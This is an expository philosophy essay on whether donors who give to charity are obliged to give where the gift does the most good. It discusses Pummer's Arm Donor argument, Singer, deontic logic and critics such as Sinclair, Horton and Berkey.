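# Are We Obliged to Do the Most Good If We Do Any? Conditional Obligation, Effective Altruism and Sinclair's Objection

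## Beneficence, optional sacrifice and effective altruism

Beneficence, in moral philosophy, means doing good to other people. Philosophers have long argued about how much of it is a duty. More recently, some have asked what people owe when they choose to do more than their duty, and in particular whether someone who gives to charity must give where the money does the most good.

Suppose a woman has $1,000. She can keep it, give it to a charity that will do some good with it, or give it to another charity that will do far more good with the same sum. Neither charity harms anyone or violates anyone's rights, and she cares equally about the work of both. Losing $1,000 would hurt her enough that most people would not blame her for keeping it.

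Pummer (2016), in *Whether and Where to Give*, set out this choice in order to attack the common view that she may choose any of the three options. On this view, if she may keep the money, she may also give it to whichever charity she likes. McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, thinks most people hold this view. He thinks they would let a donor support research on a rare and fairly mild disease rather than a common and devastating one, and that many would praise the donor equally for either choice. Pummer had put the question to at least three hundred people, philosophers and others, and he estimates that about half found the common view plausible. Neither McMahan's claim nor Pummer's estimate comes from a proper survey.

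Pummer thinks that people who give to charity must, other things equal, give where the gift does the most good, even if giving nothing is permissible. This is the conditional obligation of effective altruism. It implies that a woman who gives $1,000 to a less effective charity acts wrongly, even though she does more good than a woman who permissibly keeps the money and helps nobody. McMahan calls the view "rather puzzling" for this reason.

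The answer could affect where a good deal of money goes, because charities differ so much in what they achieve. Pummer repeats a much-cited 2013 comparison by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which $40,000 can either train one guide dog for a blind person in the United States or pay for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, for two thousand people in Africa.

Some people defend the common view by saying that the money is hers to use as she pleases. Pummer doubts that ownership matters so much. If someone enjoyed helping so much that giving away $1,000 to save a life would leave her no worse off overall, the money would still be hers, yet it would seem wrong for her to keep it. If that is right, the woman in the original case is excused by the sacrifice that giving would require, and her ownership of the money matters much less. Philosophers have mostly used a different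 example to debate how sacrifice and duty are related.

### Singer's principle and the shallow pond

Singer (1972) wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* while at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. He argued from a principle that has a strong and a moderate version. In the strong version, people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. In the moderate version, they ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In one of the best-known examples in ethics, he illustrated the principle with a man who walks past a shallow pond, sees a child drowning and ought to wade in even though he will muddy his clothes.

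Singer's principle applies whether the child is ten yards away or ten thousand miles away, and however many other people could help. Even if £5 from everybody in a comfortable position would be enough for the refugees, it does not follow that a donor owes only £5, because the others will not all pay. So Singer denied that famine relief is charity in the usual sense of something good to do but not wrong to leave undone. He thought that a person who buys new clothes to look well dressed, when the old ones are warm enough, should have given the money away.

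Singer thought the strong version of his principle correct. It requires people to keep giving until giving more would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it relieves, which would bring them close to the material condition of a refugee. He added that, given the state of the world, people ought to be working full time to relieve suffering of this kind.

The pond example supports at most the moderate version of the argument, because muddy clothes are a trivial loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* notes that an argument for the strong version would have to start from a case in which rescuing someone means losing something like both legs, and few people would agree that the rescue is required. Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, argues that a duty to prevent suffering does not amount to a duty to donate to aid agencies,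 since a person could volunteer, campaign for better policy or help people directly. This limits what the example can show about giving money, but it does not challenge the idea that people must help somehow when the sacrifice is small.

Singer mainly asked whether and how much to give. In one passage he came close to asking where to give. He wrote that anyone who believed population control was the best long-run remedy for famine should support organisations working on it instead of ordinary relief. He did not develop this into a general doctrine of effective giving.

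### Consequentialism and the demandingness objection

Act consequentialism leads most directly to such a doctrine. It holds that an act is wrong if and only if, and because, some other available act would have had a better outcome. Outcomes are judged impartially, so no one's interests get extra weight because of who they are. Singer's principle is weaker. It covers only preventing bad things, and he explicitly counted doing something wrong in itself among the sacrifices that can excuse a person from helping.

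Act consequentialism requires the woman to give the $1,000 to the more effective charity, if those three options are the only ones and the money would do more for others than for her. Both alternatives violate the same general duty to bring about the best outcome, which covers where to give as well as whether to give.

Critics make two main objections to consequentialism. The first is that it permits too much, because it would allow, and even oblige, someone to kill an innocent person if that were the way to save two others. The second, the demandingness objection, is that it requires too much. It implies that a person must die if that would save two strangers. It also implies that she may not spend the evening watching television if she could do more good volunteering at a food bank, and may not volunteer at the food bank if she could do still more good delivering medical aid abroad.

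W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, held that people have independent duties not to kill, lie or break promises, so he could answer the charge of permitting too much. But he also held that people must produce as much good as they can when no such duty applies, which makes his view nearly as demanding as consequentialism.

Some consequentialists reply that their theory is less demanding in practice than it seems, because people know far more about what will help their own families than about what will help strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this reply does little for a well-off donor, who can hardly doubt that $1,000 would do more for people facing starvation than for her household. Others, including Shelly Kagan, accept that morality is very demanding and fault people for falling short. Pummer's argument starts by supposing that the demandingness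 objection succeeds and that some large sacrifices are optional, so it does not depend on refuting Kagan.

### Options, constraints and two kinds of reason

Three terms describe how most people's moral views differ from a duty always to do the most good. A moral option is a permission to do less good than one could, such as the permission to stay at home watching television. A deontic constraint forbids certain acts, such as killing one person to save two, even when they would lead to more good. An act is supererogatory if it is morally good but beyond what duty requires, as when a passer-by gives up both his legs to save a drowning child.

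With these in hand, the rival verdicts on the $1,000 look like this:

| | Keep the money | Give to the less effective charity | Give to the more effective charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common view | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Act consequentialism | wrong | wrong | required |
| Conditional obligation of effective altruism | permissible | wrong | permissible |

Anyone who believes in options will reject the middle row. Choosing between the other two requires a more detailed account of what an option is and where it comes from.

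Pummer answers that options come from cost, in which he includes losses to a person's projects and relationships as well as to her well-being. In later work he puts the point in terms of two kinds of reason. Sinclair (2024), in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, restates these clearly before criticising how Pummer uses them. A requiring reason tends to make an act morally required. A permitting reason can stop requiring reasons from making an act wrong, without itself making any act required.

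The pond case shows how requiring and permitting reasons work together. The threat to the child's life gives the passer-by a requiring reason to save her, and he must do so unless something blocks the requirement. If the rescue would only muddy his shoes, he has no permitting reason of any weight, so he must wade in. If he would lose both legs, that loss is a permitting reason strong enough to block the requirement, and he may stay on the bank.

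The requiring reason remains in the second version of the case, because the child's life matters just as much as before. That is why it would be admirable for him to save her even though he would lose his legs. The loss of his legs only permits him to refuse, so he may still save her. If it were a requiring reason, he might have a duty not to save her, and nobody thinks that. A single fact can sometimes be both kinds of reason, however. Pushing a stranger to the ground is ordinarily wrong, but it can be permissible if it keeps a boulder from killing someone else. The threat to that other person is both a requiring reason to save him and a permitting reason for the push.

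In the $1,000 choice, the cost of giving is a permitting reason that explains why the woman may keep her money. It is harder to see how that cost could excuse her for choosing the less effective charity, since the more effective one would cost her the same. Defenders of the common view must either find another permitting reason or deny that she had a requiring reason to choose the more effective charity.

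### Effective altruism without a duty of sacrifice

People in the effective altruism movement were particularly interested in this argument. The name dates from 2011, when a group that included the philosopher William MacAskill founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) defines it as the project of using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then using the findings to try to improve the world. Singer has sometimes described it as a duty, writing that "we should do the most good we can", but MacAskill deliberately left duty out of his definition. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent said the definition should not include any required sacrifice, and 70 per cent wanted it to contain no moral claims.

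Ordinary members were less sure. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 of them, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism more as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent more as an opportunity. The respondents had volunteered to take part, so they may not be typical.

MacAskill wanted a definition that people with very different moral views could accept. MacAskill and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Altruism*, also insist that it is a mistake to equate effective altruism with utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that measures outcomes by well-being. They add that effective altruists should pursue the most good "without violating constraints". Practical considerations also played a part. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, tried presenting the pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity, and MacAskill reports that presenting it as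 an opportunity worked much better.

All this makes effective altruism easy to join, but it leaves its members with little to say to someone who gives to the less effective charity, since she has not taken up their project and is free not to. They could tell her that she has some reason to do more good, but MacAskill himself considers that claim too weak to be interesting. Or they could appeal to consequentialism, but then they would have to tell her that keeping the money would have been wrong too. Sinclair observes that the consequentialist principle is also much less convincing than the judgment about the pond case that it is supposed to explain, so effective altruists who want to persuade people have good reason to argue from examples and leave the theory out.

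The conditional obligation falls between those two answers. It would let effective altruists say that the choice of charity is a matter of right and wrong without taking a view on how much anyone has to give. This also fits the movement's practice. Berg (2024), in *Why Ten Percent?*, finds effective altruists strict about where money goes and much more relaxed about the amount, with 10 per cent of income often their benchmark. But the two questions may not be so separate. Berkey (2020), in *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, doubts that conditional obligations can keep effective altruists out of the argument about demandingness.

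Three philosophers have done most to shape the debate. Theron Pummer argues for the conditional obligation from imagined rescues, chiefly a case where a bystander can stop either of two trains by sacrificing an arm, and then extends the verdict to charity. Joe Horton defends the obligation through what he calls the all or nothing problem. If a person may decline to lose both arms saving two children, but would act wrongly by losing them to save only one, it seems that anyone unwilling to save both ought to save neither. Pummer (2019) tries to solve this problem in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Thomas Sinclair rejects the inference from rescue to charity. In *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, Sinclair (2018) traces the mistake to a "half-hearted" non-consequentialism, in which doing the most good remains the default and options are exceptions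 to it.

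## What a conditional obligation is, and what it is conditional on

Under effective altruism's conditional obligation, if the woman gives her $1,000, she must give it to the more effective charity. Logicians have struggled for decades to interpret sentences of this kind, and some readings of this one commit Pummer to things he does not believe.

### Gentle murder

The best-known puzzle comes from a 1984 paper by James Forrester. Smith must not murder Jones. If he does murder Jones, though, he must do it gently. Both claims seem true. But suppose that Smith goes ahead. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023) sets out the argument that follows, which in ordinary words runs like this:

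1. If Smith murders Jones, he must murder him gently.
2. Smith murders Jones.
3. So Smith must murder Jones gently.
4. Anyone who murders gently murders.
5. So Smith must murder Jones.

Murdering Jones has become Smith's duty because he was going to do it anyway.

Line 5 depends on a rule of standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Under this rule, if doing one thing entails doing another, then an obligation to do the first entails an obligation to do the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* shows that, by this rule, anyone who must do a thing must also do "that thing or some other". For example, a man who must post a letter must post it or burn it. This sounds wrong, and some logicians would drop the rule.

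Dropping it would block line 5 but leave line 3, which is also unacceptable because Smith has no duty to commit a gentle murder. The mistake therefore comes earlier, in the step from "if you do X, you must do Y" and "you do X" to "you must do Y". Philosophers call this step factual detachment. Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, think detachment obviously fails here and the hard part is explaining why.

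Detachment would also undermine the conditional obligation of effective altruism. If the woman gives, detachment implies that she is unconditionally obliged to give to the more effective charity and so, by the rule above, obliged to give. Giving would therefore remove her permission to give nothing, which Pummer set out to respect. Giving, unlike murder, is not wrong. Muñoz and Pummer compare such cases to the duty to wear a seatbelt if you drive, which holds even though nobody has to drive.

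### Three readings

O(X) means "it is obligatory that X". G means that the woman gives the $1,000, and M means that she gives it to the more effective charity.

On the narrow-scope reading, the claim is G → O(M). The obligation covers only the second half of the conditional, so it detaches as soon as she gives. The reading has another defect if the arrow is the material conditional, which makes "if P then Q" true whenever P is false. It would then be true of a woman who keeps her money that if she gives, she must give to the worst charity in the world.

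On the wide-scope reading, O(G → M), the obligation covers the whole conditional, so she must either keep the money or give it to the more effective charity. Her giving does not create a separate duty to give. This reading also gives the right verdict on each of her three options.

"If she gives, she gives to the more effective charity" is logically equivalent to "if she does not give to the more effective charity, she does not give". So anyone who accepts the wide-scope claim is committed to saying that she must keep her money if she is not going to choose the more effective charity. Pummer finds this perverse because it steers people from doing some good to doing none.

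He prefers the dyadic reading, O(M/G), which means "M is obligatory given G" and is named for the formula's two places. To apply it, we strike out the options that the condition excludes and ask what the woman must do among those that remain. If we strike out keeping the money, the two charities remain. Giving to either costs her the same, but one does far more good, so she must choose that one. If we instead strike out the more effective charity, she can keep the money or give to the less effective charity. Giving does more good, but she is permitted to refuse the $1,000 cost, so neither option is obligatory. Pummer can therefore accept the conditional claim he favors without accepting the other.

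An option that has been struck out can still affect how we judge the remaining ones. Muñoz and Pummer illustrate this with an example from Horton. A guest can go to a costume party in costume, go in ordinary clothes or stay at home. Going in ordinary clothes insults the host because the guest could have dressed up. So if he is not going to wear a costume, he must stay at home, even though ordinary clothes would be no insult if he had no costume. Someone might feel that choosing the less effective charity when the better one is available similarly insults the people the better one could have helped. The dyadic reading allows that opinion but does not require it, whereas the wide-scope reading requires it.

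The notation does not determine which conditional obligations people have. Muñoz and Pummer leave the two-place formula undefined and give a separate rule for which of the remaining options are permissible. The loss of detachment does not excuse the woman either. On Pummer's view, giving to the less effective charity is wrong whatever she has decided about the rest.

### Four conditions

It is also easy to slide between different conditions, and they do not give the same results.

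In *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, Sinclair attaches the obligation to the act of giving, so the giver's motives do not matter. A man who gives $1,000 to impress his colleagues must give it to the more effective charity, just as someone who gives out of compassion must.

In trying to solve the all or nothing problem, Horton instead makes the obligation conditional on willingness to bear the cost. This condition can reach people who never give. Suppose the woman is willing to part with $1,000 for either charity but never gets round to it. Since she has not given, an obligation conditional on giving does not apply to her. If the condition is willingness, she has a duty to give to the more effective charity, since a loss she does not mind bearing can hardly excuse her. Conversely, the man with the colleagues may be unwilling to lose $1,000 for anyone in need, and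 then it is less clear that an obligation conditional on willingness binds him.

A donor may also have paid the cost already. Suppose the woman has irrevocably put $1,000 into an account that can pay out only to charities. Giving to either charity will now cost her nothing more, so she must choose the more effective one, and this obligation is unconditional. Most people will probably find this verdict easier to accept than the original one, but it covers fewer donors, because people usually choose a charity before they pay. Whether it also applies to that earlier choice is a separate question.

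Finally, people say things like "if you want to act morally, you must give effectively" or "if you want to do good, you must give effectively". The first claim adds nothing, because someone who wants to act morally must avoid the less effective charity only if choosing it is wrong, and on the common view it isn't. The second is false as it stands, since the less effective charity does good too.

It becomes true if her aim is to do the *most* good she can with the $1,000. If she has that aim, knows which charity does more and still picks the other, she is inconsistent. But this "must" is like the one in "if you want the job, you have to interview", which Muñoz and Pummer set aside because it concerns only the means to an end. A burglar who wants an empty house must wait until the owners go out, but he has no moral duty to wait. The woman could also become consistent by giving up her aim, but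 that would not show that her choice of charity was morally fine.

So this sort of argument works only on people who share the aim. Dillon Bowen has argued that most donors do share it, at least on reflection, and that ineffective giving is a problem because cognitive biases lead people to act against their own preferences. If he is right, it is useful to tell donors this. But Berkey points out in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* that the argument gives no grounds for criticizing a donor who has thought about it and still prefers the opera house.

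### A project or a moral view

MacAskill left duty out of his definition of effective altruism. He compares defining it to engineering, because he was designing a useful concept rather than describing a basic truth about morality. The definition covers how well people use what they give, not how much they give. The only "ought" that follows from it is the kind that comes with having an aim. Timmerman (2019), in *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*, compares this "ought" to the sense in which someone who takes up veganism as an optional project ought not to eat meat.

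MacAskill considered adding a conditional obligation, under which anyone trying to use resources to do good ought to do the most good, within moral constraints. He thought the case against this was weaker than the case against requiring sacrifice, but he left it out. Some reasonable views, he says, allow a person who need not do any good to aim at doing less than the most. He was also unsure how far such an obligation would extend, such as whether it would bind someone who had already given away most of her money and now wanted to spend a little on a less effective charity she cared about.

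A contributor to the movement's online forum, in *Clarifying the core of Effective Altruism*, found it odd to leave out what people morally should do. Berkey goes further and argues that effective altruism has a moral core with three parts: people's needs and interests give others strong reasons to help them, everyone's needs matter equally wherever they live, and people should decide how to help on the basis of evidence. He infers from the second part that well-off people have some *unconditional* obligation to give, though he leaves open how much. He does not think a multimillionaire who gives away a tenth of one per cent of her income, however carefully, can plausibly call herself an effective altruist.

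Berkey appeals mainly to what effective altruists do. They criticise people who spend heavily on luxuries as well as people who give to rich universities, and a conditional obligation gives no grounds for criticising someone who gives nothing. He also finds it puzzling that anyone would join a social movement while thinking its values optional, and he doubts that people in the civil rights movement thought that way.

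The criticism is good evidence that many effective altruists hold moral views of this kind, but weaker evidence that the views belong in the definition, because members who criticise luxury spending, as Singer does, could be speaking for themselves. The civil rights comparison is also disputable. That movement demanded that people stop wronging others, and the two sides disagree about whether people who decline to give are wronging anyone. The conditional obligation depends on whether Pummer's argument works, not on how effective altruism is defined. If the argument works, it binds even donors who have never heard of effective altruism.

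### What she would do later

Both definitions leave unclear what counts as the most good a person can do, partly because people do not always follow through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes a dispute over whether what a person would freely do helps determine what she ought to do.

Timmerman's example concerns Brandi, whose friend Chad has invited her to hear him play. It would be best if she went and was supportive, and she could do both. But Chad is a mediocre musician, and if she went she would get irritated and fail to support him, which would hurt him deeply. Declining would be better than that. Possibilists say that Brandi must accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts open to her over the rest of her life. Actualists say she must decline, because what would happen if she declined is better than what would happen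 if she accepted.

Actualism and possibilism each have implausible implications. Sally has $500. If she keeps it until tomorrow, she could give it to a charity that would save three lives, but she would freely choose to buy a concert ticket instead. Knowing this, she buys the ticket today. Actualism implies that she never had a duty to save the three people, because keeping the money today would not have led to their rescue, and tomorrow the money is gone. Her own selfishness has therefore freed her from the duty. Now suppose that the profits from a ticket bought today would save two lives. Possibilism implies that she must keep her money, even though she would then save nobody.

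Timmerman argues that effective altruists have relied on both views without noticing. When critics call effective altruism too demanding, Singer warns against sacrifices that leave people bitter, and MacAskill warns against careers that lead to burnout. Timmerman takes this to be actualist reasoning, because it adjusts the advice to what people would do. But he takes effective altruists' advice not to favour charities close to one's heart to be possibilist, because it ignores the possibility that donors who favour those charities would keep giving for longer.

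The point about burnout is not entirely convincing. A possibilist can take account of anything that a person cannot help, and people often cannot help burning out. The charge of inconsistency is stronger where a person would choose to stop giving. Suppose that $1,000 does ten units of good at the more effective charity and one unit at the other. If the woman gives to the more effective charity, she will give $1,000 once and then lose interest. If she gives to the other, she will give $1,000 every year for twenty years. Actualism favours the less effective charity, by twenty units to ten. Possibilism favours the more effective one, because she *could* give to it every year for twenty years and do two hundred units of good. The phrase "other things equal" in the conditional obligation does not settle the matter, since the two views disagree about whether her later choices should count.

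Timmerman proposes a hybrid view that is possibilist about moral obligation and actualist about practical advice. Sally acts wrongly unless she saves the three, but given how she would behave tomorrow, the practical advice is to buy the ticket today and save two. Timmerman thinks the same reasoning shows that people with weak wills should often give to less effective charities, even though they could and morally should do better.

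This solves the problem of what to tell Sally, but it means advising her to do something wrong. The gentle murder case suggests that this is not much of a drawback. "If you are not going to save the three, save the two" is advice to someone who will not do her duty, just as "if you are going to murder, do it gently" is. On the dyadic reading, a possibilist can offer that advice without conceding that saving only two is permissible, because the conditional obligation does not imply an unconditional obligation to save the two, even when Sally is not going to save the three.

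## The argument from rescue cases to charitable giving

The main argument that donors have a conditional obligation starts from a rescue in which the rescuer loses an arm.

In Pummer's Arm Donor case, one runaway train is heading for a stranger and another is heading for a hundred strangers. A bystander can stop either train by laying her arm on the rails, but she cannot reach both in time and has no other way of saving anyone. Pummer assumes that losing an arm is bad enough that she may refuse, whether it would save one life or a hundred.

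She may therefore do nothing, even though all hundred and one people will die, or she may give up her arm to save the hundred. But it seems wrong to give it up to save only the one, since she could have saved the hundred by losing the same arm.

The argument depends little on the gruesome details. Readers can replace the arm with severe pain if they prefer. Philosophers who doubt that a rescuer must save the larger number can suppose instead that stopping one train does one unit of good and stopping the other does a hundred.

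Pummer credits two earlier philosophers with similar cases. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola 2024) retells one that Derek Parfit published in 1982. A man is about to lose both arms, and a passer-by who steps in, at some risk to himself, can save either one arm or both. Parfit thought it would be "grossly perverse" to save only one. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan imagined a burning building that nobody has a duty to enter. Someone who does go in and finds a child and a caged bird may not carry out the bird and leave the child.

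Kagan's case is less like giving to charity than it seems. By the time the rescuer chooses between the child and the bird, he has already run the risk, so he is like a donor whose money is already in an account that can pay out only to charities. Most donors decide whether and where to give at the same time. A reader of the blog post that Pummer later developed into his article raised a further problem. Perhaps the rescuer is permitted to stay outside only because he doesn't know there is a child in the building.

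A case in the same post deals with the timing. One person is drowning in West Lake and a hundred are drowning in East Lake, and the bystander is fifty miles to the south. Travelling to the lakes would cost her $200, and Pummer assumes that she may refuse. If she goes, she can launch a boat on either lake at almost no further cost, and it seems clear that she must save the hundred. So far this matches Kagan's case. Pummer then moves the lakes a hundred miles apart and puts the bystander halfway between them. She can pay $200 to go west, pay $200 to go east, or stay where she is, and it still seems wrong to go west.

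In Arm Donor, the bystander also has all three options at once and knows who is on each track, so the worry about the child in the building doesn't arise.

### The argument in steps

Pummer's argument runs as follows.

1. Because losing an arm is so costly, the bystander in Arm Donor may save nobody.
2. She may not lose her arm to save the one when she could lose it to save the hundred.
3. So a person can be free to choose whether to help without being free to choose whom to help.
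4. Giving money does not differ from giving an arm in any way that would restore the freedom to choose whom to help.
5. So even if a donor may keep her money because giving it would cost her a lot, it is wrong for her to give it to a charity that does much less good than another, if the better gift would cost her no more and other things are equal.
6. Donors often face choices like this, because charities that matter equally to them differ greatly in how much good they do with the same money.
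7. So donors often act wrongly by giving to the less effective charity, even when they could permissibly have given nothing.

Line 3 contradicts what Pummer calls the Common Assumption, that anyone who is free to decide whether to help is also free to decide which helpful act to perform. Arm Donor is a counterexample, which is enough to refute such a general claim, but it doesn't follow that charity is a counterexample too. A critic could agree about the train cases and still think that donors may give wherever they like.

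This is partly why Pummer also defends a general principle, Avoid Gratuitous Worseness (weak). It is wrong to do something with a much worse outcome, judged impartially, than another available act if the better act requires no greater sacrifice from you and all other things are equal. Under this principle, it is wrong to save the one, because saving the hundred is much better and the bystander loses an arm either way. The principle does not make it wrong to do nothing, because either rescue requires a far greater sacrifice than standing still. It is weak because it does not apply if the better act requires even slightly more sacrifice. Pummer also defends stronger versions that still apply when the better act requires some extra sacrifice.

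Pummer allows for two kinds of doubt. Some people think it would be good to create many more happy people, but not wrong to decline, even if doing so required no sacrifice. They can limit the principle to acts that fail to help or protect existing people who are not very well off. Others doubt that anyone can rank charities that work on very different problems. Pummer accepts that there may be no best charity, only a top group whose members are roughly equal or impossible to compare. A donor may then choose any charity in that group, and she acts wrongly only if she gives to one outside it.

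"Much worse" is also vague. Suppose $6,000 would save one life at one charity and two at another. That difference is enormous to the person who dies, but tiny next to the difference in Arm Donor. Pummer thinks it may be wrong to choose even a *somewhat* worse act when the better one requires no greater sacrifice, but he doesn't need that claim, because the differences between charities he has in mind are much bigger than two to one.

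### The only wrongdoer

On Pummer's view, a woman who gives $1,000 to the less effective charity acts wrongly, but one who permissibly keeps her $1,000 does not. McMahan, in a passage Pummer quotes, asks whether we can really believe this when the wrongdoer is also "the only one who has done any good at all".

Pummer replies that whether an act is permissible depends on what else the agent could have done. If there were no train on track B, a bystander who gave up her arm for the stranger on track A would be a hero. With a hundred people on track B, she makes the same sacrifice for the same stranger, but she also refuses to do something much better without sacrificing any more. Pummer thinks that McMahan's question has force only if we compare the small gift with keeping the money and forget that the donor had a third option.

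The general point about alternatives is not very controversial. Timmerman also starts from it, though he thinks it is surprisingly hard to determine which alternatives count as available. We still need to explain why adding the third option makes the small gift wrong but leaves keeping the money permissible. Pummer's account of cost offers an explanation. A bystander who keeps her arm can tell the hundred people on track B that saving them would have meant losing it, but a bystander who saves the one person has no such excuse, because she lost her arm anyway.

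A reader of Pummer's blog post still found it odd that the worst of three options could be permissible when the middle one is not. Anyone who believes in deontic constraints has to accept something similar, though. Killing one person to save two has a better outcome than standing by, but most people think it is wrong. The parallel is imperfect, because the person killed would have been better off if the agent had done nothing, whereas giving $1,000 to the less effective charity leaves nobody worse off than if the donor had kept it. The hardest part of Pummer's view to accept is that this donation is wrong anyway, and this is also the source of the all or nothing problem.

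Pummer considers the worry that people who read his article will stop giving, since that is the cheapest way to avoid acting wrongly. He answers that a true claim can have bad effects, and he doubts that many readers would react this way. If charities differ as much as he thinks, a few donors who switch to a better charity would also make up for many who stop giving. One donor who switches to a charity that does a hundred times as much good makes up for ninety-nine who stop, but if the better charity does only twice as much good, each donor who switches makes up for only one.

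The other worry is that his view permits a donor to switch from the less effective charity to giving nothing, which sounds wrong. Pummer offers two replies and doesn't choose between them. He could say that switching is permissible but reflects badly on a person who does it only to avoid the wrong of giving to the less effective charity. Or he could say that the donor may keep her money only for a suitable reason, such as wanting to avoid the cost of giving. The second reply makes the permission depend on her motives, so if two donors each keep $1,000, one could act wrongly and the other not. That is a large concession for a view that began with costs and outcomes.

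### From limbs to money

Pummer extends the argument from train rescues to charitable giving by asking whether sacrificing money is morally different from sacrificing an arm. If it is not, then a person who may not sacrifice her arm for the smaller rescue instead of the larger one also may not give $1,000 to the less effective charity instead of the more effective one.

Someone could appeal to property rights, but Pummer doubts that these permit a person to save one stranger when the same $1,000 would save a hundred at no greater cost to her. Others may appeal to "bare moral freedom", a permission to do less good that does not depend on cost or ownership. Even if such a freedom exists, Pummer finds it implausible that it would cover this choice.

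This argument is only as strong as the list of differences he considers. A person could accept both answers and think some other difference matters, for example that the people on the tracks are in immediate danger in front of the bystander, or that they have a right to her help that the beneficiaries of many charities lack. A defender of the argument could reply by examining each proposed difference in turn or by relying on the general principle, which applies to limbs and money alike. But someone who thinks rescue is special will also doubt the general principle, and will see Arm Donor as support for a narrower principle.

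### How much charities differ

Line 6 is a factual claim about donors and charities, so it could still be false even if the moral part of the argument works. Pummer's main illustration compares spending $40,000 on one guide dog with spending it on surgery for two thousand people with trachoma. The example suits his argument because both gifts help people with eye disease or blindness. A donor who cares about blindness in general, and not particularly about dogs or her own country, may find the two equally close to her heart.

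Later papers give less dramatic figures. *Effective Justice* (Crisp and Pummer, 2020) cites the same 2013 work by Ord but gives the number of people the $40,000 would help as "over one thousand people". *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (Caviola, Schubert and Greene, 2021) puts the cost of saving one person from trachoma at $100 and the cost of a guide dog at $50,000. Dividing one figure by the other gives the last two columns below.

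| | Cost of one guide dog | People helped with trachoma for the same sum | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pummer (2016) | $40,000 | 2,000 | $20 |
| Crisp and Pummer (2020) | $40,000 | over 1,000 | under $40 |
| Caviola and colleagues (2021) | $50,000 | 500 | $100 |

The latest figure for the cost of helping one person with trachoma is thus five times the first, and the ratio has fallen from 2,000 to 500. This correction matters a lot to anyone who wants to know what $1,000 will buy, but it makes little difference to the argument, because a ratio of 500 is still five times the ratio in Arm Donor.

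The comparison is also an extreme one, chosen to make a point. Caviola and colleagues report that experts think the best charities working on global poverty are about 100 times as cost-effective as typical charities in the same field. This figure is expert opinion, so it is less solid than a measurement, but it does compare charities with a similar purpose, which is the sort of comparison Pummer needs. Schubert and Caviola still used it in 2024, and they named charities that prevent malaria and vitamin A deficiency among those that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends.

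In his blog post, Pummer put the cost of saving a life at roughly $3,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which he called arguably the most cost-effective life-saving charity. He admitted that his $200 rescue was unrealistically cheap. Such estimates go out of date quickly, and this one is more than a decade old, but his argument depends only on the relative cost of saving a life at different charities. If every charity became ten times as expensive, a donor would have just as much reason to prefer the better one, though perhaps also a better excuse for giving nothing.

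These numbers also measure only how much good a charity does on average with each dollar, while a donor needs to know how much good her own dollars would do. A charity with an excellent record may have run out of cheap opportunities, or her $1,000 may make no difference to what it does next year. Pummer assumes that large differences in averages generally mean large differences in what an extra gift can be expected to do, and he calls this assumption debatable. It seems reasonable when one charity's average is a hundred or more times another's, but when it is only twice as high, the uncertainty could easily be larger than the difference.

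Donors also tend not to know any of this. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Effective Altruism*, reports that when he and Caviola asked people how much more effective the best charity is than an average one, the median answer was 1.5 times. Someone who believes that is not knowingly refusing to do a hundred times as much good. McMahan notes that philosophers like Pummer and Horton limit how much research donors must do. They hold that a donor must do the most good she can given the information she could reasonably be expected to get. If so, how often donors act wrongly depends partly on how easy it is to find good information about charities.

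### Costless Good and Costless Aid

Horton and Pummer (2017) defend the conditional obligation in *Effective altruism for everyone*. They start from claims about rescues, such as that it is wrong to sacrifice an arm to save one stranger rather than five, and argue that these support a general principle called Costless Good. Under this principle, it is wrong to make a sacrifice to do some good if the same sacrifice would have done more good elsewhere.

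Costless Good differs from Avoid Gratuitous Worseness (weak) in two ways. It applies to any greater good, however small the difference, so a donor who saved one life with $6,000 when she could have saved two would act wrongly under it. It also applies only to people who give something up to promote some good. A man who could save a stranger by pressing a button but doesn't bother violates Avoid Gratuitous Worseness but not Costless Good, because he has given up nothing.

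Horton and Pummer acknowledge that Costless Good is controversial. The reason is easy to see in a case less urgent than the trains. Suppose a woman gives $1,000 towards new seats for a concert hall, when the same money would have improved the sound, which the audience would have enjoyed somewhat more. Costless Good implies that she acts wrongly, but most people would say that she made a slightly poor choice of gift.

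The weaker principle, Costless Aid, avoids this. On this principle, people have a claim to aid if they are badly enough off and aid would help them enough. A person who makes a sacrifice to meet some claims acts wrongly if the same sacrifice would have met claims that together weigh more. Concert-goers are not badly off, so they have no claims, and the principle does not apply to the choice between seats and sound. The people on the train tracks do have claims, and so do people going blind from trachoma, if distance doesn't matter.

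Moving from goods to claims lets Horton and Pummer appeal to thoroughgoing non-consequentialists, who deny that doing the most good is the default and build morality from duties and the claims people have on one another. These non-consequentialists have no reason to accept Costless Good, since they don't think a better outcome is enough to require anything of them. They can accept Costless Aid, because it only concerns which claims to satisfy when they can't satisfy them all. Pummer's 2016 suggestion about existing people who are not very well off would have narrowed his principle in a similar way, but he offered it mainly to avoid a problem about creating people.

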